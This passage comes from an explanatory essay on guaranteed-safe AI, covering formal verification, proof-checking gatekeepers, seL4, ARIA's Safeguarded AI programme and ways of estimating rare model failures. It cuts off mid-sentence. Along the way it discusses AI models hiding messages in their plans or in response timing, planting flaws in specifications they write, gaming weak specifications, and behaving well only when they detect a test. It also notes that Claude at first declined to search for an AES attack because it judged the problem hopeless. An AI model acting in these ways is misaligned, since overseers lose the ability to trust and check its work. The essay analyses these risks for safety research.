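Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, and replies that a vague but true model can still support useful conclusions. Ammann adds that any other approach to safety also rests on beliefs about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong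 and why. He doesn't oppose formal methods in general, and he maintains a widely used tool for testing software against stated properties.

Writing assumptions down is useful because other people can then challenge them, but Hatfield-Dodds's point still holds wherever nobody can check them. The case for models is strongest in mature engineering. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this partly by building bridges that their theory could describe. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, similarly argues in a comment on Ammann's post that the aim is to design AI systems that people can verify, rather than verify existing ones.

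The paper also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't clearly follow, because an AI trying to cause harm needs to predict the results of one plan, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form people can't read.

Dickson next objects that a model needs detailed data about starting conditions, which nobody can collect for a human brain or body. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need exact data. The water tank proof, for example, allowed for an error of 2 cubic metres in the gauge. The reply doesn't hold where small errors grow quickly, and Ammann accepts that the framework suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

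Even a sound proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a device has a hidden flaw, or whether an online chatbot is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system with tamper-resistant hardware. This would probably work for software, but people would still have to trust whoever made and inspected the hardware.

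Dickson also doubts that AI will help soon enough, because the hardest work is in modelling and specification, while AI is best at finding proofs. AI has since become very good at proofs, so more of the remaining difficulty now lies in modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with these as well, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft specification allows. People would still have to audit the result, since an AI that wrote the whole model could build its own mistakes into it or deliberately hide something in it.

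Some defenders of the framework complain, with some justification, that Dickson attacks claims the paper doesn't make. Dickson describes the framework's supporters as promising failure rates of 0%, and takes the boldest statements from an earlier paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts bounds on probability, and some of its goals are narrow, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. But one of its eight examples, which Dickson criticises directly, is much more ambitious. It is a system that rejects any genetic sequence people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances.

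### The test case of biology

Companies use DNA synthesisers to make genetic material to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

Ammann answers with an over-approximation. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

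This is a much smaller problem, but it still requires a reliable model of how proteins interact, and the test covers only viruses. The bacteria that cause cholera, for example, do their damage with a toxin and don't need to enter human cells. Ammann presents the test as part of a larger defence system and says the whole system is too hard for current capabilities.

Omohundro replies in the comments on the post that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine can't make anything else. This is far easier than verifying a property of living things. But the proof no longer guarantees that the sequences are harmless. The board has to judge that, and researchers have to wait for its approval before they can make anything new.

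### Whether verified systems can compete

Developers have a reason to skip a safety measure if it takes a lot of money or time, or makes the AI perform much worse. This burden is often called the safety tax. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proofs can keep it low in the long run, because developers can reuse a world model and a specification for each new AI. Suppose the model and specification for a power grid cost £10 million, and checking each new AI against them costs £200,000. If thorough testing without them costs £2 million per AI, proofs become cheaper overall from the sixth AI onward. The saving shrinks if the grid changes often and engineers have to keep updating the model.

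Some people propose using AI only to produce verified software and other tools, in place of AI systems that act in the world. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks the arrangement is unstable, because anyone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having it write each answer as commands for a robot.

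Omohundro replied that an AI could solve any problem people care about by taking a formal description of it and returning a solution with a proof. A simple program between the AI and the world, called a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block any solution whose proof failed. A proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find, so the gatekeeper could be small enough for people to understand completely. The AI itself could still be a large neural network, which partly answers the objection about performance.

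A gatekeeper doesn't answer the objection about stability, because it protects people only from an AI that has to go through it. Omohundro accepts that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm. The plan therefore needs either protected infrastructure or a rule that everyone follows. Agreement on such a rule has become less likely, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, which sets out the plans of a British research programme based on the framework.

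In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters defend the framework in two incompatible ways, citing closed and well-understood settings to argue that it is feasible and the need for guarantees about the most advanced AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answered that many narrow applications can add up. Verified software and hardware could protect power grids and water supplies from attack by people or by AI, even if nobody ever verifies a general-purpose assistant. This would be useful, but it would protect some of the things an AI might attack without guaranteeing how the AI itself will behave.

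### The problem of manipulation

Ammann intends the framework for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. One reader asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation, or build a sound over-approximation of the human mind.

A dangerous AI could hide messages in the details of its plans. Ammann proposes limiting how much it can choose. Suppose 1,023 plans would pass the verifier's check. The AI can pick any of them or decline to answer, so it has 1,024 possible messages and can send 10 bits of information. If it must also prove that its plan is the only correct one, it can only give that plan or decline, so it can send only one bit. In the water tank example, the operators could ask for the longest safe run in whole minutes, and the only correct answer would be 14.

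Another reader extended this into a rough safety rule. People would assume that a message of fewer than *N* bits can't seriously manipulate anyone, and stop using the AI before it had sent that many. But nobody knows a safe value for *N*, and it may depend on how quickly the bits arrive. A thousand one-bit answers can carry as much information as 125 characters of ordinary computer text. The AI could also send information by varying how long it takes to answer.

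Counting bits doesn't limit what a plan does to people once they carry it out. An AI that manages a supply chain affects which goods are in the shops, and through them what people buy and talk about. davidad suggested that very capable systems should have no influence on people's minds except through achieving goals agreed in advance. Collman replied that this would still let a malicious superintelligence manipulate people indirectly. Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, had asked a similar question about the earlier plan. Anything an AI does to achieve its goals will have countless side effects on the future, and Dai could not see how the rules would allow these effects yet stop the AI from spreading propaganda.

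For now, supporters deal with the problem mostly by narrowing the framework's use. Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Dalrymple thinks a very capable general-purpose chatbot can't be safe until somebody solves the harder problem of giving AI the right values. Until then, he would use such systems for tasks with little human contact, such as designing robots that install solar panels and talk to people only from a fixed script.

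## How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a system meets its specification. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and small neural networks. Nobody has yet used it to guarantee the effects of a powerful general-purpose AI, so these smaller projects are the best evidence of what such a guarantee would take.

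### A verified kernel under attack

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, which manages memory and decides which programs may communicate. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how its developers proved that its C code does exactly what a formal specification requires. This rules out whole classes of bugs that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The developers also proved that seL4 enforces its access rules, that it can stop two programs from interfering with each other, and that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does. Without the last proof, a faulty compiler could have undone the others.

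The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. The team spent two person-years writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine on general proof tools. The kernel is fast enough for practical use. In a standard test of message passing, it needed 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took only three person-years, including its proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it took less work than a verified kernel. A compiler is easy to specify, because the compiled program must do the same thing as the source program. It also works in more than ten steps, which its developers could prove separately. A kernel has neither advantage, and an AI that acts in the world is harder to specify than either.

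DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether software of this kind could protect real vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used vehicles that included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Professional attackers tried to break in at several stages, and they usually had six weeks and access to all the source code.

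| Stage | What the attackers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Full access to the vehicle and its code | They took control of it in flight |
| Quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | Wireless access | They could not break in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter running seL4 | Wireless access, then full control of a Linux system on board | They could not disrupt either vehicle's operation |
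| Helicopter with verified limits on where it may fly | Malicious software in a camera or from a maintenance worker | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone |

The third stage is the most relevant to AI because the engineers had not verified the Linux system. They put it in a separate compartment and relied on the proof that seL4 keeps compartments apart. When the attackers attacked from inside that compartment in flight, they destroyed the quadcopter's camera software, but the flight controls kept working.

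A developer could also put an untrusted AI in such a compartment. The flight controls didn't need anything from the camera software, but people run an AI to use its output. Even if a verified kernel stops the AI from overwriting the flight controls, a pilot can still follow its bad advice.

The proofs also left out several kinds of attack. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. The engineers proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. An attacker could still send valid messages with stolen credentials or use a jammer to stop messages from arriving.

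CompCert shows how much such gaps matter. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs in 2011, including a few in CompCert. Those few were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the hardware model, which CompCert's proof assumed to be correct. After the developers fixed them, about six processor-years of testing found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code, while every other compiler the researchers tested did produce some.

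### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to develop a program and its proof together, because proving things about finished code is harder. A trained neural network is an example of the harder case, since no engineer wrote it with a proof in mind.

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. If a network classifies an image *x*₀ correctly, they try to prove that it gives the same answer for every image *x* within a small distance ε:

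‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(*x*) = class(*x*₀)

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain the main method, which calculates limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. In their example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂

*y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

*z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂

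The simplest version of the method calculates that *y*₁ and *y*₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so *z* must lie between −4 and 4. But *z* = 2*x*₁, so it always lies between −2 and 2. The method does not account for the fact that *y*₁ and *y*₂ depend on the same inputs, so its limits are sound but too loose to prove that *z* never exceeds 3.

One remedy is to keep track of how each layer depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact range here. Another is to split the problem into cases. Cutting the range of each input in half gives four cases, and even the simple method then shows that *z* is at most 3 in all of them. But the number of cases can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLUs, a very common and simple type of unit, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

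Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 tools solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The success rate is weak evidence of how well the tools work on neural networks in general, because the entrants voted on which problems to include and the proposers chose networks that the tools could handle.

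| Network in the 2026 competition | Number of weights | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | It classifies a sentence and its paraphrases correctly |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Its turn advice follows set rules over ranges of flight conditions |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
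| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

The leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their models, but the open model Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights. That is about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Language models are transformers, and Qwen is more than five million times the size of the competition's vision transformers. The researchers who supplied these networks deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

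The properties are also small. One set of problems covers a robot's camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The chatbot filter is the closest to AI safety, because one of its two versions has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the result. The tools check only the small network, and only for inputs within a box around the paraphrases that the researchers generated, so a user may find a wording that falls outside it.

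Whole language models pose a further problem because their input is text of varying length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts, so no verifier can try them all. It has to reason about sets of prompts that share a simple description, and the set of requests for dangerous help has none. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, but its bounds for the whole model rest partly on measurements from sample prompts, and the paper explicitly disclaims any formal guarantee for all inputs.

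Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as engineers write code to suit a proof, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained this way on a standard set of small images classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. The same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 had an accuracy of 57.2% and a provable share of 35.5%.

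Verifiers themselves contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. The binary search proof had the same kind of gap. Some tools instead check the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that these tools solved less than 10% of test problems involving whole networks.

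### When finding the proof is no longer the hard part

In 2026, AI systems found computer-checked proofs for several major open problems in mathematics. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small, well-tested program checks every step. If AI can do the same for software, a correctness proof like seL4's, which took 11 person-years, could take a small fraction of that time.

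AI already speeds up related work. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect answers, although nobody has proved the tool itself correct.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to get the specification right. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but only the user can tell which specification is right.

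A specification can also be too weak. In another of Lahiri's examples, a program has to find the elements that two lists share. An AI wrote a specification requiring that everything in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But an empty result always meets both requirements, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass verification.

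In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be right in every case, not just the tested ones. That is true if the specification is right. If the specification is weak, an AI rewarded in training for accepted proofs has an incentive to find programs that satisfy it without doing the intended task, such as one that always returns an empty list, as Goodhart's law would predict.

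Lahiri describes a way to find such weaknesses automatically, starting from examples with known answers. A specification should accept the right answer and reject altered versions of it. For example, the right answer for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] is [2, 3].

| Proposed result | Weak specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
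| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Nothing | Accepts | Rejects |

The weak version catches one of the three wrong answers. The corrected version, which requires the result to contain an element if and only if both lists do, catches all three.

Software can also ask the user about cases where different readings of a request lead to different results. In a study with 15 professional developers, a tool that did this raised the share of AI-written code they correctly judged from 40% to 84%.

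Both methods need someone who can recognise a right answer. This is easy for short lists but much harder for an AI's plan for a national power grid, because nobody has a collection of plans with known long-term effects. Lahiri notes that results so far mostly cover self-contained functions, and that it isn't clear what a specification would look like for some real software, such as a system that trains machine-learning models.

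### How a British programme changed its aim

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. Its backers hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper that checks its proofs.

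ARIA intended to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning for this. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He said general-purpose models would probably soon gain most of the abilities the money was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

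The £18 million went instead to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs for people to inspect. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that another reason for changing course was that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity.

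ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. HACMS did similar work, and its leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave the interview.

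The reasons for the change were faster progress in AI and politics, not a failed proof, so the episode is not evidence that a gatekeeper is technically impossible. But it does weaken the case for relying on one, because a programme that set out to build gatekeepers for powerful AI now starts with software, where specifications are easier to write and HACMS had already succeeded.

The new plan also depends more on ordinary AI safety than a guarantee might suggest. Ammann writes that the programme doesn't need to trust AI agents blindly, but that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the programme's open questions is whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so part of the money pays for better ways for people to write and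 audit those specifications and assumptions.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics argue that verified AI is mathematically impossible. Their best-known support is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

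No checker can always tell whether a program will ever open a certain floodgate. Suppose one could. Take any program *P* that has no access to the gate, and write a new program that runs *P* and then opens the gate. The new program opens the gate exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues applied this construction to containing a superintelligence, with harm to people in place of the floodgate. They concluded that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will cause harm. A method that depends on always getting this answer therefore can't contain a superintelligence that can run any program. Nayebi's theorem about agents modified by an attacker is the same type of result.

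These theorems rule out a single procedure that handles all programs, but they don't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. A program that only counts to ten obviously finishes, and people have proved the behaviour of seL4, a much larger program. Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to verify. For HACMS, they created a programming language that deliberately can't express every possible program, which made it easier to guarantee that code uses memory safely.

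A gatekeeper doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject any plan that lacks a valid proof. Undecidability therefore makes the system less useful but not more dangerous. The loss of usefulness could be large for an AI that writes and runs its own code, because it would be restricted to programs that are easy to verify.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a different kind of limit. They define three properties:

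- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, *A* is an AI that judges whether programs always finish. Someone writes a program that runs *A* on the program's own code. The program runs forever if *A* answers that it finishes, and otherwise stops at once. A safe *A* can't answer that the program finishes, because that answer would be false. The program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is safe can follow this reasoning and prove that the program finishes, so a human can solve a problem that *A* can't.

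The result depends much on its definitions. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system could meet the definition and still cause harm. The human's proof relies on complete trust in *A*, and someone who thought *A* was right only 99.9% of the time would have no proof. A second trusted AI could also solve the problem, since the program refers only to *A*. People have similar blind spots. For example, no one can give a true yes-or-no answer to "Will you answer no to this question?" Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they accept that looser definitions could be useful in practice. But they show that a similar limit holds under one looser definition, which lets the AI give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers.

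The theorem is no obstacle for a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper has to be safe and trusted but doesn't have to solve every problem a human can.

### Whether every safe system has a proof

Omohundro has made the opposite claim, that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, a standard language for mathematics. By this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every situation, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true.

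The axioms that describe a real system normally fit many other situations too, and the theorem guarantees a proof of safety only if the system is safe in every situation they fit.

The water tank from the previous section shows the difference. The verifier rejected the 20-minute plan because the town might use as little as 0.5 cubic metres a minute. Suppose the town never uses less than 1.5. Then the level can't rise above 62 + 20 × (3.1 − 1.5) = 94, so the plan is safe. But the original axioms can't prove this, because they also allow water use low enough for the tank to overflow. Adding the true minimum as an axiom makes a proof possible, but someone has to find out that minimum first, and it can't be deduced from the original axioms.

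The claim also fails for pure software, where nobody has to measure anything. Suppose a program searches through every proof from a fixed set of axioms and opens the floodgate if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the gate stays shut forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that consistent axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a program can list them, so such axioms can't prove that this program is safe. Stronger axioms can, but the same method then produces another safe program that they can't prove safe.

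No engineer would write such a program on purpose, so this counterexample matters little in practice. Missing facts about the world are the more serious gap in the argument, because they affect every physical system. Even when a proof exists, the completeness theorem doesn't limit its length. Omohundro accepts that proofs for complex systems can be very long, which is one reason to design systems for verification. The developers of seL4 and CompCert did this, and they didn't need a theorem guaranteeing in advance that a proof existed.

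## Putting a number on the risk of failure

Few AI systems will have a proof like seL4's any time soon, so developers mostly rely on tests. Regulators in other industries often ask for a number, such as the chance of a serious accident per year. Tests can support such a number for common failures, but developers need either an enormous number of trials or extra assumptions to support one for rare catastrophic failures.

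### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest failure rate they can't rule out is

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

One failure raises this limit to about 4.7/*n*. People send language models billions of requests a day, so the last column of the table shows how many failures each limit would allow at that scale.

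| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures allowed per billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but a clean record can't show this.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 prompts and makes 1,000 slightly reworded copies of each. If the copies nearly always get the same result as the original, the three million trials provide little more evidence than 3,000 would, and they support a limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate.

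### When real use differs from the tests

The formula applies only to requests like those in the tests. Suppose a model fails on every request in a certain dialect, and one test request in ten million is in that dialect. Three million trials then have a 74% chance of including no requests in the dialect, so the developer will probably conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. If the product becomes popular where people speak the dialect, and the dialect's share rises to one request in 10,000, the failure rate will be 100 times that limit.

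Attackers cause a similar shift on purpose, so a limit on the share of ordinary requests that fail doesn't limit their success.

A system that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because if it behaves well whenever it detects one, even a billion clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. The developer can't fix this by adding more trials of the same kind.

The same request can produce different replies, because language models choose their words partly at random. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

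| Model | One reply, always using the likeliest next token | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, and with so many replies, even rare errors can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The large differences between models suggest that such errors don't explain the whole result, but the highest figures may be somewhat inflated.

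### Two years of review and 60 hours of search

Expert review can be stronger evidence than random testing, because reviewers look for the attacks most likely to work. But the value of a review depends on how well the reviewers can search for attacks, and no formula turns a period of review into a failure rate.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify that digital information is authentic. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University, meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The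 researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether anyone could find one. One of Claude's agents dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The expected computation needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK now needs keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

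Nobody had deployed HAWK, and such reviews are meant to find flaws before deployment. Still, the two years of review had shown only that reviewers hadn't yet found the flaw. Similarly, an AI safeguard that has survived many attacks might still fail against a stronger attacker.

HAWK is one case, and people hear about it because the attack succeeded. Anthropic also had Claude attack AES, a cipher that experts have studied since before it became a US standard in 2001. Claude sped up the best attack by a factor of 200 to 800, but only on a version weakened to seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and the attack remains impractical. Claude had at first declined to look for a better attack because it considered the problem hopeless, so a failed search may also mean that the searcher gave up early.

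### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a failure is too rare to see in ordinary tests, testers can use importance sampling, which means making the failure more common and then correcting for that when they estimate its probability. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make a less safe version and sample replies from that version. The more the alteration raised the probability of a harmful reply, the less that reply counts in the estimate.

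Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to a certain request once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version does so once in 10. Among 500 replies, the altered version gives about 50 harmful ones. If each of those 50 was 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered version as from the original, each counts as a thousandth of a reply, and the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original would probably include no harmful ones.

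In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works poorly if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harm the original does. They reduce this risk by mixing the two models and choosing the alteration carefully. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

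In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the results of requests that nobody has tried. They estimate the probability that each test request produces bad behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. They find that if the highest probability is 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, *k* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

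| Number of requests | *k* | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |

The numbers in the table are only an illustration. In experiments on misuse with Claude models, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the true risk 86% of the time. Forecasts of the probability for the worst single request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Each forecast relies on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set and assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tests, so it accounts for the size of a deployment but not for distribution shift or attackers who adapt.

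### When even a search finds nothing

Some failures depend on inputs so unusual that a search may never find one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on a problem where they could measure the right answer. They gave three very small language models random strings of text, such as fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular word would be the model's top prediction. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find words that were the top prediction between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

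Some of the methods used importance sampling and searched for strings that produced the word. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, did not need to find such strings. It recorded the model's internal state for each random string, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counted how many of the artificial states would produce the word. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

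Wu and Hilton found that the search methods did best and that both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But many estimates were exactly zero, and their scoring formula could not handle zeros. They therefore adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without this adjustment. The search methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest words, which is the worst kind of mistake in a safety test. Quadratic logit decomposition became the best of the older methods, although it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words.

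They also built a new method that approaches a rare event in stages. If there are six stages, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each from the one before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, but each stage is common enough to sample. The new method's estimates were less biased than the older method's but varied more from word to word, and some were far too low. The older method scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. A safety auditor might therefore prefer it, but its tendency to overestimate in these tests doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the next model's risk.

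Wu and Hilton are interested in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would. A model that behaved well until it saw evidence of real use could be similarly hard to catch. They suggest defining a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in use, even if only with a tiny probability, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe over that range. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

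A later study from the same organisation, the Alignment Research Center, presents a method that uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer of a network changes it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. The result doesn't show that the method would work for a trained language model, whose inputs have no such simple description.

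### A cautious bound on harm

Another way to go beyond counting is to check each proposed action against several theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories that all fit the data, where one is correct but nobody knows which. If only a few theories correctly predict harm, averaging all the predictions could hide the danger. People can instead act on the most pessimistic prediction, because the true risk can't be higher than that.

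Real theories differ in how well they fit the data, so the method ignores those that have become too improbable. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps theory *i* if

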